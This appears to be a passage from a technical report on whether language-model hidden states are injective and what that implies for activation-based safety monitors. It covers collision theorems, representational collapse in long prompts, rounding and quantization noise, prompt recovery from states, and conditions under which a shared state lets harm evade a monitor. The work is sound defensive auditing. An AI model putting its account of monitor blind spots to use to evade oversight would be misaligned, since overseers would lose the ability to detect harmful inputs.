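In the toy model, the prompts "a b c" and "b a c" have the same last token and the same average, so they collide for every choice of parameters. A proof has to rule out such a collision for every pair of prompts.

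For a real transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and study the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

$$g(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions, and quotients whose denominators are never zero. A transformer with smooth activation functions is built entirely from these functions and operations. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set without volume, like the planes in the toy model. ReLU lacks this property because it is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive ones.

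It remains to find one parameter setting at which $g$ is not zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for each kind of pair:

- If the prompts end in different tokens, switch off attention and the other layers, so that the last state is just the last token's embedding. Give the two tokens different embeddings.
- If the prompts have different lengths, do the same but let the vectors that encode position differ.
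- If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, find the first position where they differ. Set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that position and copies information about its token.

If one parameter setting separates a pair, then almost all settings do. Because there are finitely many pairs, the settings at which any pair collides still form a set of measure zero, so random initialization avoids them with probability 1.

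Training by gradient descent with a step size between 0 and 1 leaves the chance of a collision at zero. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. A step can flatten a spread-out distribution into one point. For example, with the one-parameter loss $L=\theta^2/2$ and $\eta=1$, a single step sends every starting value to 0. Whether this happens depends on the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which is $1-\eta$ in this example. For a transformer, the determinant is again a real-analytic function of the parameters. Nikolaou and colleagues calculate that it is positive when all parameters are zero and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, the step stretches and squeezes small regions but never flattens them, so the parameters still have a probability density afterward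 and the chance of a collision is still zero. The argument also covers training on small batches, in any order.

A monitor often reads a middle layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for every parameter setting, or almost every setting separates all pairs.

Researchers have since extended the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, under the same assumptions, different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) concludes that when a developer steers a model, changing its behavior by altering its hidden states directly, almost surely no real prompt produces the altered states. An auditor who searches for collisions by adjusting a state instead of a prompt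 will therefore probably find a state that no real prompt produces.

### Models and readings that the theorem doesn't cover

Nikolaou and colleagues name several exceptions. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Someone could also force a collision by making two position vectors equal and suppressing every other signal of position. Random initialization and ordinary training have probability zero of producing either case, but editing the weights by hand could. Rounding and non-smooth activation functions also fall outside the proof. The smoothness requirement excludes few current models, since all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, meet it.

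The proof's assumption about position is more restrictive. It assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which affect only the weights that attention assigns to earlier tokens, not the vectors it averages. With RoPE, some prompts collide whatever the parameters are.

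If each word is one token and nothing precedes the prompt, "poem" and "poem poem" end in the same internal state. Both positions of the second prompt start with the same vector. Attention weights sum to 1, so a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Both positions therefore leave the first layer in the same state as the single "poem", and the same reasoning applies at every later layer. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that, after one layer, the gap between a repeated token's last state and the state of a single copy is at most a constant times the number of other tokens in front, divided by the number of repetitions, which makes the gap zero when there are no tokens in front.

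Models usually place a special start token before the prompt, which removes this collision. If the last position attends equally to every position, it averages the start vector with one copy of "poem" in the first prompt and two copies in the second, so the results differ. By the argument above, because one setting separates the pair, almost every setting does. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that models with RoPE, or with no position encoding, failed badly at some counting tasks without a start token, and that adding one could fix the failures on sequences like those in training. A full theorem for RoPE would need a separating setting for every pair of prompts, which the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't supply.

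Monitors that average the states over all tokens also need a separate proof. An average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic, so the same method works, but only if each pair of prompts has a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different averages. Without a start token, "poem" and "poem poem" have the same average as well as the same last state.

A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many parameter settings, and any finite set has measure zero. A theorem that holds outside a set of measure zero therefore guarantees nothing about any particular stored model. Von Strauss makes a similar point about training, where rounding, gradient clipping and low-precision updates can all break the argument that collisions never arise. The theorem is still a good reason to expect no systematic collisions in a smooth model with position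 vectors, but finding out whether a real model has collisions requires testing it.

### Search for colliding prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They compared the last token's state for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if every coordinate agreed within a relative tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and an absolute tolerance of $10^{-8}$. In their plots, they also marked a distance of $10^{-6}$ as the collision threshold. They found no collision in any model at any layer tested. The table lists the smallest distance between any two prompts' states in four of the models.

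| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 or 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.136 to 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 8.780 or 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The paper gives conflicting last-layer distances for three of the models. The value 1.274 appears for Mistral in one place and for Llama in others, which looks like a copying error. The conflict doesn't affect the conclusion, because even the smallest last-layer distance is 620,000 times the threshold. The smallest first-layer distance is only about 1,000 times the threshold.

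For Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in blank lines at the end. This is reassuring, because a monitor could confuse such pairs without causing harm. But a random sample of text contains few pairs that differ only in the word that makes a request harmful, so we can learn little from it about how close those pairs are.

In a second search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the smallest distances, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again finding no collisions. That figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives over 34 billion token pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives only about 13 billion pairs for all 10 prompts together. For both models, the search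 covered every one-token continuation of those prompts and no other continuations.

Another experiment used prompts that differed only in text irrelevant to the next token. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over "the lazy", so the next token was always "dog". Depending on the model, the closest two states were between 0.012 and 0.087 apart in the first layer and between 3.5 and 18.9 apart in the last. The state at the final position therefore still depended on the passage before the sentence.

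These tests used fairly precise numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions after rounding the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits, but this produces a slightly different network and doesn't round the states themselves. Von Strauss rounded the states. He ran 100,000 texts, mostly film reviews and web pages, through Llama-3 and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and looked for last-token states that were identical in every bit. He found none at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding each number to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mainly in its deeper layers.

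The method of rounding explains much of this. For each layer, von Strauss took the largest absolute value $R$ of any entry in any state and used a step size of $2R/(2^b-1)$ for $b$ bits. If the largest entry is 150, the 4-bit step is $300/15=20$, and every entry between −10 and 10 becomes zero. A few very large entries can therefore erase most of the others. There were enough available values, since 4,096 entries of 4 bits could in principle label vastly more than 100,000 prompts. Von Strauss notes that setting the scale separately for each coordinate or ignoring outliers could reduce the damage. A developer who compresses states before a monitor reads them should test the compressed states, because results for the original states don't apply to them.

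An auditor can repeat the exact test with little computation. Von Strauss computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each state. Identical states have identical hashes, so sorting 100,000 hashes brings every exact match together without comparing 5 billion pairs. The auditor should hash the vector that enters the probe, or the average if the monitor averages over tokens, in the number format of the deployed system. The auditor should also add pairs of prompts that the monitor has to tell apart, such as a request and its negation.

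### Recover the prompt from the states

If different prompts always produce different states, it should be possible to recover the text from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that does this using the states of all positions at one layer. The first position's state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for each later position in turn. A prompt of $T$ tokens needs at most $T\,|\mathcal V|$ trials. In practice the algorithm needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

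SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered 100-token prompts exactly, including random strings of tokens. On versions of Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts while trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

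These results are strong evidence that the states of all positions together identify the text, but weaker evidence that the last token's state alone does, because SipIt uses a separate state for each token and only has to decide which token comes next. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover a whole prompt from its final state to future work. Developers who store hidden states to train a monitor should still treat them as user text. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored states as a functionally lossless copy of the input.

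### Why collisions must exist in stored numbers

It would be a mistake to read the theorem as saying that a running model has no collisions. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes $4{,}096\times16=65{,}536$ bits, so it has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token adds $\log_2 128{,}000\approx16.97$ bits to the number of possible prompts. The prompts outnumber the states once

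$$T>\frac{65{,}536}{16.97}\approx3{,}862.$$

So among all prompts of 3,863 tokens, at least two must have exactly the same stored state at the last position. The same counting argument applies to a 4,096-number average over all positions. These collisions don't contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. In exact arithmetic the two states would differ, but rounding removes the small difference.

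Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count to limit what a transformer can write. If the model can't resolve differences smaller than $\varepsilon$ and its vectors stay within a radius $r$, then prompts of $m$ positions with $d$ numbers each can lead to at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. The exponent contains the prompt length because Meyer and colleagues count the vectors at all positions. For the same reason, the collision argument fails for a monitor that reads every position. Each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 128,000, but it also adds another 65,536 bits of state, so the prompts never outnumber the combined states.

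Two different prompts of equal length can produce the same internal states at every position only if their states match at the first position where their tokens differ. The search over every possible next token tested exactly this case, in which the preceding text is identical and only one token changes, and found no match for the 10 prompts it covered. Both the count and the measurements therefore favor a monitor that reads all positions.

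When a monitor reads only one position, the counting argument proves that collisions exist but not how to find one. If states were spread evenly over all $2^{65{,}536}$ values, a random search would need around $2^{32{,}768}$ prompts to make a match likely. Real states are far from evenly spread, so fewer prompts would be needed, but 100,000 ordinary prompts produced no match.

The count also doesn't show that the colliding prompts would be meaningful. Almost all sequences of 3,863 random tokens are gibberish, and every collision at that length might involve at least one of them. Suppose that sensible text carries about 3 bits of information per token, so that there are roughly $2^{3T}$ sensible prompts of $T$ tokens. Beyond about 21,800 tokens, the length of a short book, sensible prompts outnumber the states, so some of them must collide. Both texts in such a pair might still be harmless.

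### Differences lost before the network

Some differences between texts never reach the network. Software often cleans up a prompt before splitting it into tokens, for instance by converting unusual characters to standard ones. One common method, Unicode's NFKC normalization, replaces superscript digits with ordinary ones, so "10⁵ cells" becomes "105 cells", a different quantity. Some tokenizers also convert all letters to lowercase or replace every character they don't recognize with the same "unknown" token, and a system may cut off text beyond its length limit.

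Two prompts that become the same token sequence have the same hidden states at every position and layer, so neither a probe nor the model can distinguish them. The theorem doesn't apply, because it treats them as one prompt. The collision tests miss such cases too. Von Strauss shortened his texts to a fixed number of tokens and then removed duplicates, so any texts that had become identical counted only once.

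An auditor should therefore compare token sequences before comparing states, which takes almost no computation. If two prompts with different meanings have the same tokens, the collision comes from the software that processes text before it reaches the model, and only a check on the original text can tell the prompts apart.

### Preserved information may still be unreadable

If every prompt has its own state, the distributions of harmful and benign states are exactly as far apart as the distributions of harmful and benign prompts. In exact arithmetic, the best possible monitor of the last token's state could then do as well as the best possible monitor of the tokens themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is correct under the theorem's assumptions, but the particular probe a developer has may do worse than the best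 possible monitor.

Suppose a model encoded each prompt as a string of digits $d_1d_2d_3\dots$ and stored it as the single number $0.d_1d_2d_3\dots$. Every prompt would have its own state, so no information would be lost. But a linear probe on one number can only check whether that number is above or below a threshold. If a prompt were harmful exactly when its fiftieth digit was 7, the probe could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the state would contain that digit.

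The theorem also holds before training, so a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, separates all prompts as surely as a trained one. Separation alone therefore can't show that a model represents harmfulness, or anything else, in a form a small classifier can use. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* treats it as an open question how the recoverable information in a state relates to the directions the model uses for prediction. In the lazy dog experiment, the final states were all different, but the distances between them don't show whether a probe could tell a passage about chemistry from one about chess.

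## Test for near-collisions from length, precision and noise

The injectivity theorem establishes only that the distance between two prompts' states is almost surely not zero. An auditor also has to find out how small that distance gets and whether rounding errors are large enough to hide it.

### How close is too close

When we subtract two scores of a linear probe with weights $w$, the constant $w_0$ cancels:

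$$|s(h)-s(h')|=|w\cdot(h-h')|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only if the states differ exactly along $w$.

Suppose a probe has $\lVert w\rVert=0.2$ and flags every score above 0, and a harmless prompt scores −0.3. The prompt's decision margin, the gap between its score and the threshold, is 0.3, so every state within $0.3/0.2=1.5$ of the harmless one also passes. A harmful prompt whose state is 0.8 away scores at most $-0.3+0.16=-0.14$, so the monitor misses it. If rounding moves each state by at most 0.5, it changes each score by at most 0.1, so the harmful prompt still scores at most −0.04 and passes on every run.

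A different probe might do better, but noise would limit it too. Rounding can put each of the two states anywhere within 0.5 of its exact position. The states are only 0.8 apart, which is less than $0.5+0.5$, so the two ranges overlap and no probe is guaranteed to separate the prompts on every run. With errors of at most 0.3, the ranges would not overlap. Von Strauss proves more generally that if the closest two states in a set of prompts are $m$ apart, errors smaller than $m/2$ leave all the states distinct, while slightly larger errors can merge the closest pair.

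### Long prompts that differ by one token

The final states of some pairs of prompts get closer as the prompts get longer. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt of $n-1$ tokens followed by a token $a$ with the same prompt followed by $a$ twice. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the distance between the two final states falls below any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ once $n$ is large enough. They call this representational collapse.

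The cause is the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. A position with score $k_i$ receives the weight

$$\frac{e^{k_i}}{\sum_j e^{k_j}}.$$

If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no attention weight exceeds $e^{2B}/n$. With $B=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, a single token gets at most 0.74% of the attention, so the extra $a$ hardly changes the average that the last position receives. The last position also keeps its own earlier state, which is why the proof requires both prompts to end in the same token. The two final states are therefore close after the first layer, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

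A small example shows how this fits with injectivity. Suppose each state is a single number, attention is uniform, the first $n-1$ tokens have the value 1, and the token $a$ has the value 2. The last position then receives an average of $1+\frac1n$ in the first prompt and $1+\frac{2}{n+1}$ in the second. These averages differ for every $n$ above 1. But many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. With $n=600$, the averages are about 1.0017 and 1.0033, and both round to 1.

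The theorem assumes that the influence of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Otherwise, an extra token at the end could change all the attention weights at once, because it moves every earlier token one step further from the last position. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one prompt and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, and the total variation distance between the two sets of weights stays at 0.46 however long the prompts get.

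Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, object that no standard language model satisfies this assumption. They prove a broader result that requires only that the positional information stay bounded, as it does with rotary embeddings. For every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$, independent of the prompts' length, such that if two prompts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their positions, their next-token probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof shows that the last position's states stay close at every layer, so the result also applies to a monitor that reads a middle layer.

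The proof again relies mainly on the fact that a few tokens can't receive much attention. If the largest $e^{k_i}$ is at most 50 times the smallest, changing 0.1% of the tokens can redirect at most 5% of the last position's attention. Positions soon after an early change can shift much more, because they have few other tokens to attend to. Most of the proof shows that there are too few such positions to matter.

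For safety, this result is more worrying than the one about repeated tokens, because changing one word can make a request harmful, while repeating the last token rarely does. Any single change before the last token falls below the fraction $\delta$ if the prompt is long enough. The theorem doesn't give this length for a real model, and it could be far longer than any prompt the model accepts.

Collapse also depends on softmax, which never gives any token a weight of exactly zero (Lee, 2025, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*). *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) constructs a counterexample using a form of attention that can assign zero weight. The two final states in that example stay about 0.354 apart at any length, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

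### Collapse in real models

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open Google model from 2024, by taking the difference between two prompts' states at the last layer. They asked the model to count the 1s in a string of 1s. Once the string had about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the state by little more than machine precision. With random digits that ended in either a single 1 or two 1s, the difference shrank more slowly with length. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

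Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's most capable models, also began to miscopy the last digit of such strings at around 300 digits. These models are now several generations old, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

Pasten and colleagues tested more recent models, though only their outputs. They gave each model a string of 190 zeros and 100 variants in which one randomly chosen zero was changed. No model changed its next token for any variant. They also gave models 100 pairs of Python functions that differed in one token and asked whether each function contained a syntax error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer for 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 for none. A model can represent an error in its hidden states and still answer wrongly, so these tests are only weak evidence about what a monitor could detect.

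### How much one token can move a state

Collapse concerns particular pairs of prompts. A related idea, over-squashing, describes how strongly a state can depend on each token of a prompt. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where it means the loss of information when a network compresses too many inputs into a fixed-size vector.

Let $v_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $y_n$ the last position's final state. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of attention weights at layer $\ell$ with 1 added to each diagonal entry, because every position also keeps its own state. If we fold the effects of normalization into the constant $C$, the bound by Barbero and colleagues is

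$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\rVert\le C\,\bigl(A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(1)}\bigr)_{n,i}.$$

The matrix product sums all the paths by which information can travel from token $i$ to the last position, each weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have many such paths, and the last token has only one.

*Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) derives a matching bound for the average of all positions' states, which replaces the last entry of column $i$ of the product with the column's average. The table gives both bounds, divided by $C$, for a three-token prompt in a two-layer model with uniform attention.

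| Token | Bound for the last state | Bound for the average state |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.28 | 2.34 |
| Second | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Third | 1.78 | 0.59 |

For the last state, the middle token has the lowest bound. This fits the common finding that language models retrieve information better from the start or end of a long prompt than from the middle, although Barbero and colleagues attribute the end's advantage to habits learned in training. For the average state, the last token has the lowest bound because it can affect only one of the averaged states. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a final word that turns a harmless request into a harmful one changes only one of the 1,000 states.

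The bound can't prove that a monitor is blind to a token, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that this ignores the queries and keys, the vectors from which a model computes those weights. A word that strongly attracts attention can move the last state much further than the bound suggests. The bound also describes only small changes to an embedding, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change.

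### Why changes stay local

Trained models also limit how far information spreads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. Many heads place most of their weight on the first token, usually a start token, which contributes almost nothing to the result. Researchers call this an attention sink. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average.

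To see what sinks do, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the states. The states changed much more without the start token. Sinks therefore help a monitor by keeping the states at different positions from blending together, but they also reduce the effect of a changed word on later positions. A probe on the last token may miss a change that is obvious at the word's own position.

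Even there, the difference can be small. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differed in one token, using a Llama-type model with 1 billion parameters. For some kinds of token pairs, the average distance between the states stayed small through most of the network and grew only in the last few layers. Part of that growth may reflect longer vectors, because von Strauss found that states get longer with depth, often sharply near the end.

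The last token's state seems to lose exact wording before it loses the topic. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a system to reconstruct a text from a single last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B. A standard score for word overlap with the original fell from about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens to 0.36 for texts of 64, while measures of topic and meaning declined more slowly. A better decoder might recover more words. Still, detecting a dangerous topic is probably easier for a probe than making a distinction that depends on a single "not".

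### Measure the margin on a set of prompts

Von Strauss proposes two measurements of how close a model comes to collisions. One, the separation margin, is the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a set. To estimate it, he finds the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbor and takes the 1st percentile, the value that 1% of these distances fall below. The percentile is less sensitive to a single odd pair than the true minimum is. Dividing the margin by the average length of the states gives a relative margin that can be compared across layers and models. In a small GPT-2 model that he trained from scratch, the relative margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout training.

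The co-Lipschitz constant is the smallest distance between states per changed token:

$$\alpha=\min_{s\ne s'}\frac{\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert}{d(s,s')},$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the number of positions at which two prompts of equal length differ. He estimates it from 50,000 random pairs of prompts, again using the 1st percentile.

Von Strauss measured the relative margin and the co-Lipschitz estimate in Llama-3 and Qwen models for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. The relative margin was fairly stable, but the co-Lipschitz estimate tended to fall as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. He concludes that changing a token moves the state less in a long prompt.

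But the fall has a simpler explanation. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so $d(s,s')$ is close to the full length of the prompt. If prompts become 32 times longer and the distances between their states stay the same, the estimate drops to about one 32nd, regardless of how much a single token changes the state. The estimate for the GPT-2 model is 0.002 after dividing by the average norm of the states. Two 500-token texts would give the same value if the distance between their states equaled that average norm.

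Nikolaou and colleagues also found no sign that the states of ordinary prompts collapse together as the prompts get longer. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, the smallest distance between any two prompts' states rose quickly for short prompts and then leveled off well above zero. The collapse theorems concern prompts that share nearly all their tokens, so this result is consistent with them. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so an auditor has to construct them, for example by taking a harmful request, changing the word that makes it harmful, and surrounding both versions with the same harmless text. The auditor can then plot the distance between the states as that text gets longer.

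Coarser numbers also reduce the margin. If software rounds each of a state's $d$ entries to a multiple of $\Delta$, the state moves by at most $\sqrt d\,\Delta/2$. By the half-margin rule, no two states merge as long as

$$\Delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

For a state of 4,096 numbers, the step must be smaller than $m/64$, where $m$ is the true smallest distance. The 1st percentile that von Strauss plots is larger than $m$, so using it instead can make a format look safe when it isn't. A step that breaks the rule doesn't necessarily cause a collision.

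In von Strauss's tests, rounding the states to 8 bits reduced the margin slightly. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it much more, enough to cause the exact collisions described earlier. He also counted pairs of states less than 0.01 apart in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the model's normal precision, these pairs appeared only in the early layers. After rounding to 4 bits, they appeared throughout the network and were most common in the last third.

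### How much the same prompt's state varies

The same prompt doesn't always produce the same state. A computer rounds after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On graphics processors, that order can change with the batch size, the number of prompts the processor handles at once.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this noise in three models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. It compared 32-bit numbers with two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range than float16 but is less precise. The table shows how far the last prompt token's state typically moved when only the batch size changed, as a percentage of the state's length.

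| Model | 32-bit | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | invalid | 0.49% |

Float16 was about eight times as precise as bfloat16, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. Gemma's states contained values too large for float16, so most of the stored results weren't numbers. An auditor should check for this first, because a probe's output on such a state is meaningless. The noise did not grow much through the network and was typically 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in an early one.

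Khatri then trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Each probe was trained on states produced under one configuration and tested on states from the others. For probes on the last prompt token, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When the same probe classified the same prompts in two runs, only 0.076% of verdicts differed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size didn't change any verdicts.

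Probes that read the model's reply were less stable. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, although accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because most gains and losses canceled out. The verdicts changed mainly because the model had written something different. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the two replies then diverge. Where the tokens matched at every point checked, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they didn't.

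These figures probably understate the problem for safety monitors. Sentiment and spam are easy to classify, so few examples lie near the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their inputs are harder to classify and false alarms must be rare. The tests also used small batches for a commercial service.

### Set the noise floor

A sensible noise floor is the distance a state moves when the deployed system processes the same prompt under different conditions. In Khatri's models, this distance is about 1% of the state's length in bfloat16, 0.15% in float16, and at most about a millionth in 32-bit arithmetic. An auditor can provisionally count two prompts' states as the same if they are closer together than the noise floor.

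Most ordinary prompts are far above the floor. The relative margin of 0.2 in von Strauss's GPT-2 model is 20 times the bfloat16 floor, though the two figures come from different models. In the one-number example, by contrast, the two averages come within 1% of each other at about 100 tokens, long before both round to 1.

Comparing the distance between two states with the total noise can overstate a monitor's blind spots. Suppose rounding moves a state of 4,096 numbers by a total distance of 1, spread evenly over all directions. The typical error along any one direction is then only $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}=1/64$, or about 0.016. Two states 0.1 apart differ by a tenth of the total noise, but by more than six times the typical error along the line between them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a probe that reads exactly that direction would be wrong on fewer than one run in 1,000. Real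 noise isn't spread evenly. Khatri found that it tends to be largest in the directions in which the states vary most, so the auditor has to measure it.

For each pair below the floor, the auditor should run both prompts many times under the range of conditions that the deployed system uses. The auditor uses half of the runs to find the line between the two prompts' average states, then projects the states from the other half onto that line. If the two groups largely overlap, the states count as the same, since even a linear probe built for this one pair would often be wrong. If the groups separate, the states are distinguishable, and the auditor can check whether the monitor's weights respond to the difference. The projected runs must be different from the ones used to find the line because, in thousands of dimensions, a line fitted to a few noisy runs will separate almost any two groups.

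## Judge whether a shared state could let harm go undetected

An audit may find an input whose hidden state is the same, or nearly the same, as that of a harmless input. Whether that endangers anyone depends on whether the harm would come from the model's answer or from a fact about the input that neither the model nor the monitor detects.

### Harmful answers and hidden facts

Suppose a request for malware and a question about baking bread produce the same complete reading, one that covers every hidden state on which the reply depends. The monitor passes both prompts, but the model can't distinguish them either, so the person who wanted malware gets an answer about bread. A collision of this kind can hide a harmful answer only if the harmless question would produce that answer just as often.

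Near-collisions make the argument less secure. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the hidden states of trained language models fall into regions. Small changes to a state barely alter the output within a region but can alter it a lot at a border. Two prompts could therefore have states that are too close for a monitor to tell apart but lie on opposite sides of a border. Such a pair would be hard to rely on, though, because if rounding noise hides the difference from the monitor, it may also move a prompt's state across the border from one run to the next.

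When the harm depends on what the input shows, it can go undetected because inputs that share a state also get the same outputs. A warehouse robot might send camera images to a model that answers whether the aisle ahead is clear. If an image of a worker lying on the floor produces the same hidden states as an image of an empty aisle, the model is equally likely to answer "clear" for both. If it does, the robot drives on. A check on the output finds nothing wrong because the word "clear" is harmless as text, and no monitor of the hidden states can tell the images apart. An image filter on a social network has the same weakness, because the harm comes from people seeing the picture.

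*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that in an idealized version of CLIP's shared space for images and text, an image of two objects keeps the same embedding when the objects swap attributes. A control panel with a red light on the left pump and a green light on the right pump would then have the same embedding as a panel with the lights reversed. A system that read only the embedding could shut down the wrong pump. The proof assumes that the space meets several conditions exactly, so it doesn't show that a real CLIP model would give the two images identical embeddings.

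### Conditions for a usable blind spot

A shared state becomes a usable blind spot only if all of the following hold:

- **The input can be realized.** It has to exist as an image file, a camera view or a sequence of tokens, and still collide after the system has processed it.
- **Someone can find it** with the access they have, unless ordinary use produces it by chance.
- **The harm survives.** The model still gives a harmful answer, or the input still shows the dangerous thing.
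- **No other check sees the raw input.**

| Condition | Image classifiers | Multimodal models | Text models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input can be realized | Shown for handwritten digits, before rounding | Near-collisions among ordinary photographs | No exact collision in tests at normal precision |
| Someone can find it | Yes, with access to the network's internals | Yes, with access to the image encoder | Not shown, except for texts that become the same tokens |
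| Harm survives | Yes, if it depends on what the image shows | Depends on which states the model uses | In the answer, only under a partial reading |
| No other check | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Often false, since many systems also check text |

For image classifiers, the evidence is strongest on whether the harm survives, since a match at one stage carries through to the final decision.

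The need for access to the network's internal values is a bigger obstacle, because all the searches described earlier used them. Feather and colleagues note that nobody can run their search on a human brain because the search requires the system's parameters and responses. Collisions also transfer poorly between networks, so a second, different network is a promising check. The experiments fed images directly to the network, so they don't show that a collision would survive a change of lighting or camera angle.

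The best evidence of trouble with unaltered photographs comes from multimodal models, which combine an image encoder with a language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested models and people with simple questions about pairs of photographs that CLIP represents almost identically. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Most of the models, which date from 2023, answered both questions about a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Two models built on CLIP did badly on largely the same kinds of detail as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7.

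However, the information was often still in the encoder. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model that uses the same encoder with its weights unchanged. CLIP compares captions with one summary vector of the image, while LLaVA receives 576 vectors, one for each patch. On one set of picture pairs that differed only in whether an object was to the left or right of another, CLIP matched both captions correctly for 1.9% of pairs and LLaVA for 93.2%. A version of LLaVA trained with only the summary vector got 8.7% of pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received all the patch vectors.

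A monitor that read only the summary vector could therefore miss a detail that the model uses. The model could still give a harmful answer to one of two inputs whose summary vectors nearly match. The experiment doesn't prove that the summary vectors were equal, because training on them may have worked badly.

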